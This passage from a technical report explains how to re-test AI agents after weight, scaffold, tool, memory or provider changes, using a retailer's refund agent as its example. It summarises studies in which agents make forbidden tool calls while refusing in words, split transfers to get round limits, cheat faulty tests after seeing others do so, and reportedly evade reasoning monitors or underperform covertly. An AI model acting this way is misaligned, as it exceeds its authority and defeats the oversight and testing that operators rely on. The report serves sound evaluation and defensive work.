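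The UltraMedical models were safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Most of the 14 pairs descend from Llama models, and every Llama model in the study violated medical ethics in more than 60 percent of cases. A model that already complies with most harmful instructions has few refusals to lose, which may explain part of the disagreement with the other studies.

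Other studies also found cases where fine-tuning did not make a model less safe. Wang, Kou and colleagues found that GLM-4-9B became slightly safer on all three sets of harmful requests after training on news stories, although the same task made the small Qwen model much less safe. When Wang, Hu and colleagues trained a model on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples, its harm score was essentially unchanged, moving from 1.01 to 1.00.

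This evidence justifies treating the old certification as uninformative after fine-tuning until someone reruns the tests on the fine-tuned model, because neither how harmless the training data is nor what it is about reliably predicts the results. It doesn't justify assuming that a particular fine-tune has made a model unsafe.

### New versions from the same developer

A new version reflects far more training than a customer's fine-tune, and its behavior can improve in one respect and worsen in another. OpenAI's recent models have changed in both directions. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card, a published safety report, that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In its announcement of the next generation, OpenAI describes a test of whether a model will exceed its authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol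 did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

A customer who had certified Sol on this test would have had good reason to welcome Astra. But a good result on one test doesn't rule out problems that are hard to detect. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it would probably not catch the model covertly doing worse work than it could, according to Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

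Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked. This is one researcher's suspicion rather than a measurement, and Transformer also reports that OpenAI's extensive evaluations suggest Astra is better aligned than earlier models.

Repeating an old test suite on a new version can show that known failures have returned, but it can't find a failure that nobody has thought to test for. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

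The retailer could follow a smaller version of this procedure. Once the new version of the agent passes the old tests, it could handle a small share of conversations while staff approve every refund. The retailer would add any new kind of failure to the test suite before giving the agent its full powers.

A new version can also weaken the methods used to check it. OpenAI found that Astra could evade the monitors that read its written reasoning when testers told it to. If a certification relies partly on such a monitor, the tester needs to test the monitor again with the new model.

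### Replacing the underlying model

When the retailer moved its agent to a successor model in March, it kept the instructions but changed the weights. Kang and colleagues designed their 5,760-run experiment to isolate this kind of change. Each of their 96 workplace scenarios offered a choice between following a rule and breaking it. In most of them, someone applied pressure, for example by claiming urgency or arguing that the rule did not apply. They ran each of three models (GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on every scenario five times under each of four conditions.

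The agent had a persona, a text telling it that rules are not negotiable, and a short memory of three occasions on which it had resisted pressure. From the four conditions, Kang and colleagues made five comparisons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| The same agent in two separate sessions | Compliance differed by 0.2 to 0.8 points, none of it significant |
| Two models with the same persona and memory | 3.3 points between GLM and Gemma, 2.5 between Gemma and DeepSeek, 0.7 between GLM and DeepSeek |
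| The same model with and without the persona and memory | They raised compliance by 5.8 points for Gemma; no significant effect on the others |
| The new agent compared with the old agent, and with the new model lacking the persona and memory | Closer to the old agent when moving to Gemma, but closer to the bare model when moving to GLM |
| The same agent with an added instruction to stay consistent after the update | No significant change for any model |

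The fourth comparison tests whether the text or the weights determine the behavior. Gemma complied in 97.1 percent of runs with the persona and memory and 91.2 percent without them, a difference of 5.8 points. GLM complied in 93.8 percent of runs with the same persona and memory, 3.3 points below Gemma, so removing the text changed Gemma's result more than switching models did. For GLM, however, the text made almost no difference. An operator who had refined the instructions on Gemma would lose their benefit after switching to GLM, even with the text unchanged.

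The agents' stated intentions gave no sign of this. A separate model graded them from 1 to 5 for commitment to the rules, and every run scored at least 4, with averages between 4.90 and 4.98 in the main condition. Yet GLM broke the rule in 6.2 percent of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5 percent and Gemma in 2.9 percent. Kang and colleagues call this the say-do gap. Because every agent promised to comply, the gap equals the violation rate, and the promises gave no information about which model would keep them. A more specific question might have separated the models, but the researchers did not try one.

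The comparisons between models are fairly uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from 0.1 to 5.3, and Kang and colleagues did not correct for testing several differences at once, so this difference could be due to chance. The interval for the 0.7-point difference runs from −1.8 to 3.5. That range includes a gap as large as the one between GLM and Gemma, so the experiment doesn't show that GLM and DeepSeek behave alike.

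Even the smaller differences matter to the retailer, because its agent fails certification if it grants more than 1 percent of forbidden refunds. A change of 3.3 points could turn a comfortable pass into a clear failure. Two models might also each break the rules in 6 percent of scenarios, but in different ones, so similar averages can hide differences in individual cases. The retailer should therefore compare the successor with the old model conversation by conversation, as it would when measuring replication variance.

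### Memory written by the old model

The retailer's agent starts each conversation without memory, but many agents keep notes for months, and the next model uses them when the old one is replaced. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested this handover with a Llama model and a Qwen model. They wrote 48 artificial histories, asked 160 questions about each, and compared how well a model answered using its own records with how well it answered using the other model's.

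When one model inherited the other's free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 points in one direction and fell by 13.28 in the other. Averaging the two gives a loss of less than two points, which would have hidden both effects. The effects probably differed because the models differ in how much they write down. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6 percent of the necessary evidence and Llama's kept 64.5 percent. When the models stored facts in a fixed format, exchanging records made almost no difference. However, the notes had less storage space than the fixed-format records, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format.

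Many agents also use a small embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that the agent can search its records. Goyal and Ray upgraded one and found that converting the whole index to the new model raised accuracy by 11.90 points, but converting half of it raised accuracy by only 4.96. The half-converted index produced no error message, so an operator would have had to test the answers to notice the problem.

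Rewriting the old notes to recover missing information did not restore 90 percent of the new model's normal performance in any of the 48 histories. With the original conversations available, the repair succeeded in 34 of the 48 for one direction of the switch between models. An operator who expects to change models should keep the original records, subject to privacy rules, and test recall in the direction of the planned switch.

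### What each weight change requires

There is no agreed standard for how much testing to repeat. The table lists requirements that follow from the evidence so far, assuming the rest of the configuration stays the same.

| Change to the weights | What the tester should repeat |
|---|---|
| None: the hash matches the certified file | Nothing on account of the weights |
| Quantization or another conversion | All certification tests on the converted file, plus tests that it still understands the task |
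| Fine-tuning, whatever the data | All certification tests, general harmful requests, and pressure over several turns in the agent's own field |
| Further fine-tuning or a safety repair | The same tests, with results compared with the certified weights as well as the latest ones, plus task accuracy and refusals of harmless requests |
| A new version from the same developer | All of the above, tests for failures reported in the new version, checks on any monitors, and a supervised trial |
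| A different model | The same as for a new version, plus a fresh measurement of replication variance and a test of whether the instructions still have an effect |
| A different model that inherits memory | The same as for a different model, plus recall from the old records and decisions that depend on them |

The retailer can't see the hash, so it can't use the first row and has to rely on the provider's version name or look for changes in behavior.

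The full set of tests is expensive, so the tester can begin with a short screening test. If the retailer's fine-tuned agent grants six forbidden refunds in the first 50 conversations, it has exceeded the limit of four for the whole test, and the retailer doesn't need to run the other 350. If it grants none, the retailer still needs to run the remaining conversations and the tests on other subjects, because the credit-risk assistant would have passed a quick check of general refusals.

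## Re-testing after adding tools or changing the scaffold

An agent can behave differently even if its weights stay the same, because the scaffold controls what text the model receives and what happens to its output. A model calls a tool by writing the tool's name and settings in a fixed format. The scaffold detects the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt.

Suppose that in August the retailer gives the agent a tool that adds store credit to a customer's account, and installs a scaffold that splits each message among several copies of the model. Before August, the agent could write "I've added $40 in store credit" but had no way to add it, and now it does. Under the new scaffold, one copy of the model might also have to decide whether a customer deserves a refund without seeing the refund policy.

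### The same questions through three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) asked six leading models from February 2026 the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the prompt. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the answer for bias, flattery, danger and factual errors, and the first copy can revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model breaks the question into smaller ones, separate calls to the model (the workers) answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

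The questions covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds) and refusal (declining harmful requests but not harmless ones that look similar). Across 60,112 scored responses, the models gave the safe answer 75.9 percent of the time when asked directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points on average, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer per 14 questions.

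The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with critic (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
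| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's row leaves out sycophancy because the older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the 2,000 sycophancy requests. A configuration record should reveal this kind of silent substitution.

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the share of answers in which Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion from 49.0 to 32.2 percent, but raised Llama 4's share from 11.0 to 29.8 percent. The average for the five models with valid data rose by 0.4 points, so an operator who read only the average would conclude that the scaffold made no difference.

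A scaffold can also improve one behavior while worsening another. Each bias question gives a short passage and asks about the people in it. The critic raised the share of correct "unknown" answers from 96.8 to 98.6 percent when the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered accuracy from 84.9 to 67.9 percent when it did. A critic added to the retailer's agent might similarly stop some forbidden refunds but also deny customers refunds they are owed. The January test wouldn't detect those denials because it counts only forbidden refunds.

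The wording of the critic's instructions also affects accuracy. In another 14,400 runs, Gringras compared review steps that made the same number of calls but had milder or harsher instructions about bias. The mildest version changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points for every model. The harshest lowered it for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22.0 for Mistral. An operator who edits one paragraph of a critic's prompt may need to re-test the agent, even though the architecture is unchanged.

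### Why splitting the questions lowered scores

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually left the choices out of the workers' prompts. Gringras recorded the prompts in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 original questions, but in none of the 150 prompts to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. The final call received the whole question again, but it also had to use the workers' answers.

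For example, a passage might mention a nurse and an engineer, followed by the question "Who forgot the meeting?" with "cannot be determined" as one of the options. A map-reduce worker that sees only the question may pick someone. On questions the passage didn't answer, DeepSeek's biased choices rose from 2.7 percent to 28.9 percent under map-reduce.

To test this explanation, Gringras gave the options back to every worker and reran 200 of the bias and misconception questions. Opus had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through map-reduce. With the options restored, it gave 186. The change recovered between 40 and 66 percent of the loss for DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.2, and none of it for Llama 4. The lost options seem to explain much of the drop for some models, though the restored prompt also told workers to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

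Knowing that a scaffold uses map-reduce is not enough to predict its effect, because the results also depend on how the software splits the work. A small test ran DeepSeek with a map-reduce chain from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. In this chain, workers also see the original question. DeepSeek's accuracy on 50 bias questions fell by 4 points, compared with 28 for Gringras's own version.

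Splitting a question can also remove cues that encourage sycophancy. Llama's sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in 25.8 percent of the sycophancy cases, compared with 50.4 percent for Opus's. Both models resisted the user's opinion much less often when the sub-questions mentioned it. This may explain why the two models moved in opposite directions, since a worker can't defer to an opinion it isn't given. But Gringras found this correlation after the fact, and the final call still included the opinion.

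Question format had a larger effect than the choice of scaffold. Gringras asked five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7 percent of multiple-choice answers and 53.3 percent of open-ended ones. Switching from multiple-choice to open-ended form also raised the share of safe answers on bias questions from 94.3 to 99.2 percent, but lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test from 85.4 to 76.2 percent. By contrast, sending the complete question to three workers and combining their answers produced 772 correct multiple-choice answers out of 1,100, the same number as asking directly.

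Part of the format gap may come from scoring, because software read the multiple-choice answers while another model judged the open-ended ones. Models did better on open-ended bias questions, so map-reduce can't have hurt performance merely by removing the options and making the questions open-ended. The damage probably involves other context that the workers lose, or the final call trying to match their answers to options the workers never saw.

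The retailer therefore shouldn't change the scaffold and the test format at the same time. If the January test used full conversations and the August test uses multiple-choice questions about refund policy, a 10-point difference in scores could come entirely from the format.

### Refusing in words while acting

Gringras's questions require only an answer, and a calculator gives a model no opportunity to do anything forbidden. The small average effect of ReAct is reassuring about an agent's answers, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would act with a refund tool.

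*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) examined models' actions directly, running 17,420 tests on six models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, including finance, law and pharmaceuticals. In 13,533 of these tests, the user asked for something the rules forbade, often using a known trick for getting a model to break its rules. Code checked every tool call against the rules, and a separate check looked for a refusal in the final reply.

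All six models sometimes refused in words and made a forbidden call in the same run. One model queried clinical data and exported a document while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorization before calling any tool, they still did both in 219 runs, about 5 percent of those with forbidden requests. When the prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 refused in words in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them.

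Some of these models may have looked up the data, recognized the problem and then declined to share the data. That is better than sharing it, but the lookup had already happened. For the retailer, a refusal at that stage would come too late, because the refund would already have been issued.

The system prompt also had a large effect. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73 percent of runs with the safety reminder, 31 percent with a neutral prompt and 16 percent with encouragement to use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided them in 95, 80 and 74 percent. Encouraging tool use made five of the six models less safe here, and adding a seemingly harmless productivity instruction such as "always check the order system before replying" is the same kind of change.

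Claude's advantage came mostly from not using tools. It made no tool calls in 74 percent of runs with the neutral prompt. Each of the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11 to 24 percent of the runs in which it used a tool. A tester should therefore report how often an agent used any tool, because a good score may reflect infrequent tool use that ends once someone encourages the agent to be more active.

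### What happens when a model gains tools

Cartagena and Teixeira always gave the models tools, so their results don't show what adding them does. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared the same kind of request with and without tools. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a plain chat request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and extra pressure to comply. They counted how often a model that had refused the chat request made an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

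| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe calls with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen was more than twice as likely to go on to make an unsafe call. Command R's low figure again reflects how rarely it called tools. It did so on only 11 percent of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

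Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The chat prompts don't mention tools, while the other versions explicitly ask the model to use them, so the difference reflects the combined effect of tool access and prompt wording.

They also looked for a cause inside the models and found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing in each one. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13 and 34 percent of unsafe tool calls in four models and 90 percent in Gemma, mostly by making the model call no tool at all. The weaker refusal signal therefore explains only part of the unsafe behavior.

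*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. The 1,500 runs used identical prompts across three conditions: no tools, tools that blocked forbidden transfers, and tools that let them through.

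Llama never broke the policy in text-only chat, but with tools it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer for 63 percent of plain requests and 85 percent of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, the user asked for $2,000 to correct an account. The chat version refused, but the version with tools sent two payments of $1,000.

Mistral's results are less clear. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly without tools, but in the detailed results Mistral without tools gave forbidden advice in 18 percent of emergency requests, the same rate at which it broke the rules with tools. On the internal adjustments, it broke the rules 76 percent of the time with tools. Tools had a large effect overall, but not for every model and every kind of request.

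*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. Kim gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmful tasks, each phrased six ways in Korean. Kim detected no unsafe responses when the models had no tools, but with tools they took unsafe actions in an average of 2.0 to 6.1 percent of runs. Urgent phrasing led to the highest rate for all three models, reaching 15.4 percent for the largest model.

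Qwen3-14B acted unsafely in 4.8 percent of runs in this experiment and 54.4 percent in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in language, tasks, tools and definition of an unsafe call, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. An operator can't apply a failure rate from someone else's benchmark to its own agent.

The evidence justifies treating a refusal in chat as untested once the agent gains a tool that could carry out the request. The three comparisons of models with and without tools mostly used older or smaller open models, so current leading models may do better. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also sometimes refused a request in words while carrying it out, so the problem was not limited to older or smaller models.

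### Tools that change under the same version number

In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 public servers responded to a set of inputs, then sent the same inputs eleven more times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed by more than their ordinary variation, although every recorded server version stayed the same.

Three of the seven were weather tools, which ought to return new readings. A fourth recommends pages of Amazon's cloud documentation, and its answers grew less like the original ones until, after 55 days, they had nothing measurable in common. The researchers attribute this to the online service behind the tool. The other three changed when the researchers reinstalled their servers, which accept a range of versions of a shared component. Reinstalling apparently brought in a different version, which changed the wording of error messages.

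None of these changes looks malicious, and some would not affect an agent. Others could, because an agent may read an error message to decide whether to retry, and the retailer's agent uses the order lookup to decide who gets a refund. The retailer should record the exact versions of a tool's components and, for tools that depend on an outside service, also check the responses.

### How many probes a tool check needs

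Chen and colleagues propose storing a tool's responses to a set of probes while people still trust the tool. Their method later resends some of the probes, removes details that should vary from the responses, such as timestamps, and measures the distance between each old and new response, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). If several tools are presented as the original, the method picks the one with the lowest average distance, or none if the result is too close.

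The following number of probes is enough to pick a correct tool with probability at least 1 − δ:

m > (2/γ²) log(2(n+k)/δ)

Here m is the number of probes sent to each candidate, n is the number of genuine tools in the registry, and k is the number of impostors, so there are at most n+k candidates. The margin γ is the gap between the average distance of the closest wrong tool and that of the right one. The logarithm is natural, and δ is the accepted chance of error.

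Suppose the retailer wants to distinguish its order lookup from one altered copy, which gives a completely different answer to half the probes. Then n+k = 2 and γ = 0.5, and the retailer accepts a 5 percent chance of error, so δ = 0.05:

m > (2/0.25) × log(4/0.05) = 8 × 4.38 ≈ 35.1

The retailer needs 36 probes. With 20 candidates instead of two, it would need only 54, because the number of probes grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The margin γ has a much larger effect. If the copy's answers differed on a tenth of the probes, γ would be 0.1 and the retailer would need 877 probes.

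The formula assumes that the probes are a random sample, that the responses don't influence one another and that the right tool is among the candidates. After an update, the retailer usually has only the new tool to examine. For that case, Chen and colleagues set a limit on how far the new responses can be from the stored ones. With the same margin and error rate, their condition works out to 30 probes.

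Long responses make changes harder to detect because one wrong field is a small part of the response. When a tool returned 40 records with one wrong field, the distance was only 0.002. The retailer could instead count any difference as a complete mismatch, which works well for tools that normally give identical answers. In one test with an agent, this stricter comparison did about as well with 32 probes per tool as the graded distance did with up to 512.

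The method can't be as strict with a tool whose answers normally vary, and it shouldn't send 36 probes to a live refund tool, because the probes would issue refunds. Tools that store information also need a clean copy for every check. Chen and colleagues tested a counter that increases with each call. When they reused the same session, even the genuine counter failed to match its own record. With a fresh copy each time, the method identified the genuine counter in all 30 trials.

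### Two changes that no probe reached

Chen and colleagues tested whether these checks protect an agent by secretly replacing tools on four servers with altered versions and running 16 tasks. Without checks, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 tasks. Checks with up to 512 probes per tool reduced this to nine. The benchmark rated every task a success in both cases, so an operator monitoring only task completion would not have noticed the errors.

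All the remaining errors came from two tools. One calculates the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The automatic probes used names with no matrix stored under them, so the genuine and altered tools both reported that the matrix didn't exist. The other tool converts a list of measurements. The probe generator could produce only seven different inputs for it, and none used a type of conversion that had changed.

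In both cases the measured distance was exactly zero. As γ approaches zero, the required number of probes grows without limit, so sending more of the same probes would never have helped. The testers needed different probes, such as storing a matrix and then requesting its determinant.

The retailer could easily make the same mistake by probing the order lookup with invented order numbers, because every version of the tool will return "order not found". It should create test orders that are late, lost, returned or already refunded, and check that the baseline includes each important kind of answer.

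### Which tests to repeat

When an operator adds a tool, the tester should repeat the full certification with the tool available, including conversations unrelated to it, since the agent may use it unexpectedly. The tester should also add requests that the agent can now carry out but could previously only refuse or agree to in words. For the store credit tool, these would include customers' requests for credit after the agent denies a refund, and their suggestions to split a large credit into several small ones.

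The tester should phrase each request in several ways. In a follow-up experiment by Kim, the phrasing that caused the most violations in the largest model exposed unsafe actions in 12 of 52 tasks, while four phrasings together exposed them in 21. Code should check the tool calls themselves, and the tester should count blocked attempts as well as completed actions. The operator should also store the new tool's responses as a baseline. If the tool reads outside documents, the tests must include documents whose contents try to hijack the model.

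A wider permission needs tests near and above the old limit. None of these experiments widened a permission partway through, but they suggest what to expect. Cartagena and Teixeira found that blocking forbidden calls made no detectable difference to how often models attempted them, although their experiment could have missed a difference of less than about 10 points. If the retailer's software blocked 12 excessive refunds in the 400 January conversations, the retailer should assume that a similar number would go through without the block, enough on their own to exceed the four failures the certification allows. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $500 also makes each mistake more expensive, so the retailer may need a stricter pass threshold even if the agent behaves as before.

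After the scaffold changes, the tester should rerun the whole certification through the new scaffold, with the same conversations, format and scoring, and compare the results conversation by conversation. The tester should also record the prompt for every call to the model and check that the refund policy reaches each copy of the model that decides on refunds. The test should include legitimate refund requests, because a new critic can make the agent refuse too often. The tester should repeat these tests when someone rewrites the system prompt or a critic's instructions.

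If the retailer adds the store credit tool and the new scaffold in the same month, it should test each change separately to find the source of any problem. It still has to test them together before release, because the scaffold might not pass the policy to the copy of the model that can issue credit.

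## Changes without a release, and takeover of a running system

An operator can schedule a re-test only for a change it knows about. The retailer chose when to install its new scaffold, but its provider can edit a filter or move traffic to different servers without telling anyone. An agent's behavior can also shift during use, through long conversations, stored memory or contact with other agents. An attacker can redirect a running session without changing the weights, tools or credentials.

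Much of the concern about unannounced changes goes back to *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 had mostly stopped writing out its reasoning, so its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and it called nearly every number composite. Half the numbers were prime, so calling them all composite would score about 50 percent. The result is therefore better evidence of a change in how the model answered than of lost mathematical skill, though software that relied on the answers would have broken either way. OpenAI offered the two versions separately, which gave customers more warning than in most later cases.

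### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Several companies have published accounts of changes that went wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. xAI explained two faults in Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, in statements quoted by VentureBeat and in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* also reports how long the May fault lasted and who noticed it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes Anthropic's report on bugs in its servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers its programming tool in 2026.

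| Case | What changed | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Further training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | April 24 to about April 29 | OpenAI watched early use and feedback over a weekend |
| Grok, May 2025 | An unauthorized edit to the system prompt dictated a response on a political topic | A few hours | Users saw claims about South Africa in unrelated replies |
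| Grok, July 2025 | A code update brought back old instructions | 16 hours | xAI saw offensive replies the next morning |
| Claude, August and September 2025 | A routing error, a server misconfiguration and a compiler bug | Misconfiguration: August 25 to September 2; compiler bug: almost two weeks; routing error: peaked on August 31 | Users reported worse answers |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users complained |
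| Claude Code, 2026 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Users complained of forgetfulness |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A prompt instruction limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Anthropic removed prompt lines one by one and ran broader tests |

By the companies' accounts, only the GPT-4o case involved new weights. A hash of the weights would have matched throughout the others.

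Checking a prompt file might not have helped much either. The May incident followed another prompt change in February, which xAI blamed on a former OpenAI employee, according to The Decoder. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. The July instructions arrived less than two months later through an update to other code. Publishing or hashing a prompt file verifies only its contents, so the operator also needs to check the text that reaches the model.

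Tests before release missed some of the problems. The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update without proactively announcing it. OpenAI now believes that several training changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy together. At Anthropic, weeks of testing found nothing wrong with the instruction to write shorter replies, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in scores on one test.

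The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning also got past code reviews, automated tests and staff use. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The retailer's 400 test conversations would not trigger a fault like this because each runs from start to finish without a break.

A fault that affects only some requests is also harder to detect. At the worst hour, the routing error affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose 16 percent of the retailer's conversations reach faulty servers, where the agent grants 5 percent of forbidden refunds instead of its usual 0.75 percent. The overall rate is then about 1.4 percent, above the 1 percent limit, but the agent would still pass the 400-conversation test about a third of the time. Chauvin and colleagues, who monitor endpoints from outside, note that the 2025 faults went undetected for weeks.

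User complaints revealed most of these faults, but complaints are a slow signal even when there are many of them. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026 but at first found the reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. By late April, Fortune (2026) was reporting canceled subscriptions and a complaint from an AMD executive that the tool was "unusable for complex engineering tasks." The retailer can't count on even this much warning, because customers rarely complain about receiving a refund they weren't owed.

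The table probably overstates how quickly people find such faults, since it includes only those that somebody noticed. It also mostly covers finished products. The Claude Code changes did not affect customers who, like the retailer, call the model through Anthropic's endpoint, but the 2025 server faults did.

### Long and resumed conversations

A configuration fault can look like gradual drift. In February 2026, an always-on personal agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5, began referring to Paul as someone else and told its user that it couldn't message them. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) first suspected that repeated automated check-ins had gradually weakened the persona. But no failure occurred in 46 trials with the persona in place, including a word-for-word replay of the incident.

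The actual cause was the scaffold, which added the persona to the system prompt when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the conversation history stayed intact. With this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and fifteen check-ins did no more damage than one. When the scaffold sent the persona every time, none of 20 sessions failed.

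Ordinary conversation could hide the fault. Some agents resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them, but when asked who was speaking, none of 18 identified itself as Paul, while 15 of 17 controls did. The scaffold also removed a revealing marker from many of the failed replies before displaying them, so a monitor should read the model's raw output.

Fraile Navarro tested one model and one persona, and measured identity rather than obedience to rules. But the missing text also included the agent's instructions for its check-ins. If the retailer's scaffold had the same fault, the refund policy would disappear from every resumed conversation. The retailer should include interrupted conversations in its certification tests and check the full prompt on every turn.

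Behavior can also drift over a long session even when the prompt is intact. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 23 models using recordings of three real working sessions, each thousands of turns long. At chosen points, they copied the conversation, asked a question in the copy and then discarded the copy, so the questions could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after filler text of the same length.

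One question was which programming language the model liked best. After filler, a model might say that it had no preferences, but after hours of coding it might simply choose Python. Another model scored each answer from 0 (the model speaks as if it has its own experiences or tastes) to 3 (it keeps to the assistant role), and the researchers calculated:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

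Over one session of 9,643 turns, the gap averaged 0.72 points. Compaction, in which the software replaces old messages with a summary to save space, did not reliably close it. A single message restating the assistant role restored the original manner in every model where this was tried.

A preference for Python is not a safety failure, so this study provides little evidence about whether long sessions weaken refusals. The sessions were also recorded in Claude Code, so most of the 23 models were continuing a conversation written by another company's model, and part of the drift may be imitation. The retailer could still use the copying method to test refusals by copying a live conversation, connecting the copy to simulated tools and having a simulated customer request a forbidden refund. The copy's promise to follow the policy would be weaker evidence, because Kang and colleagues found that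 such promises did not predict which models would break the rules.

### Memory and other agents

Stored memory can let one conversation influence later ones. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Suppose the retailer lets its agent keep notes on returning customers in September. The agent, certified without memory, could then approve a refund because an earlier note describes the customer as "always approved".

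Other agents' behavior can have a similar effect. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code the instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

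Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Ninety-four percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. These figures come from one OpenAI model, and the effect varied between models. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

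Cheating spread even when the cheats were caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, almost always marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated anyway. The record shows working code that passes the test, so agents may use it as instructions for cheating as well as a sign that cheating is allowed. When the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, agents cheated much less if honest agents had left warnings. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and 2 when there were two.

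The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Restarting an agent may therefore remove much of the influence, as long as the shared record doesn't reintroduce it.

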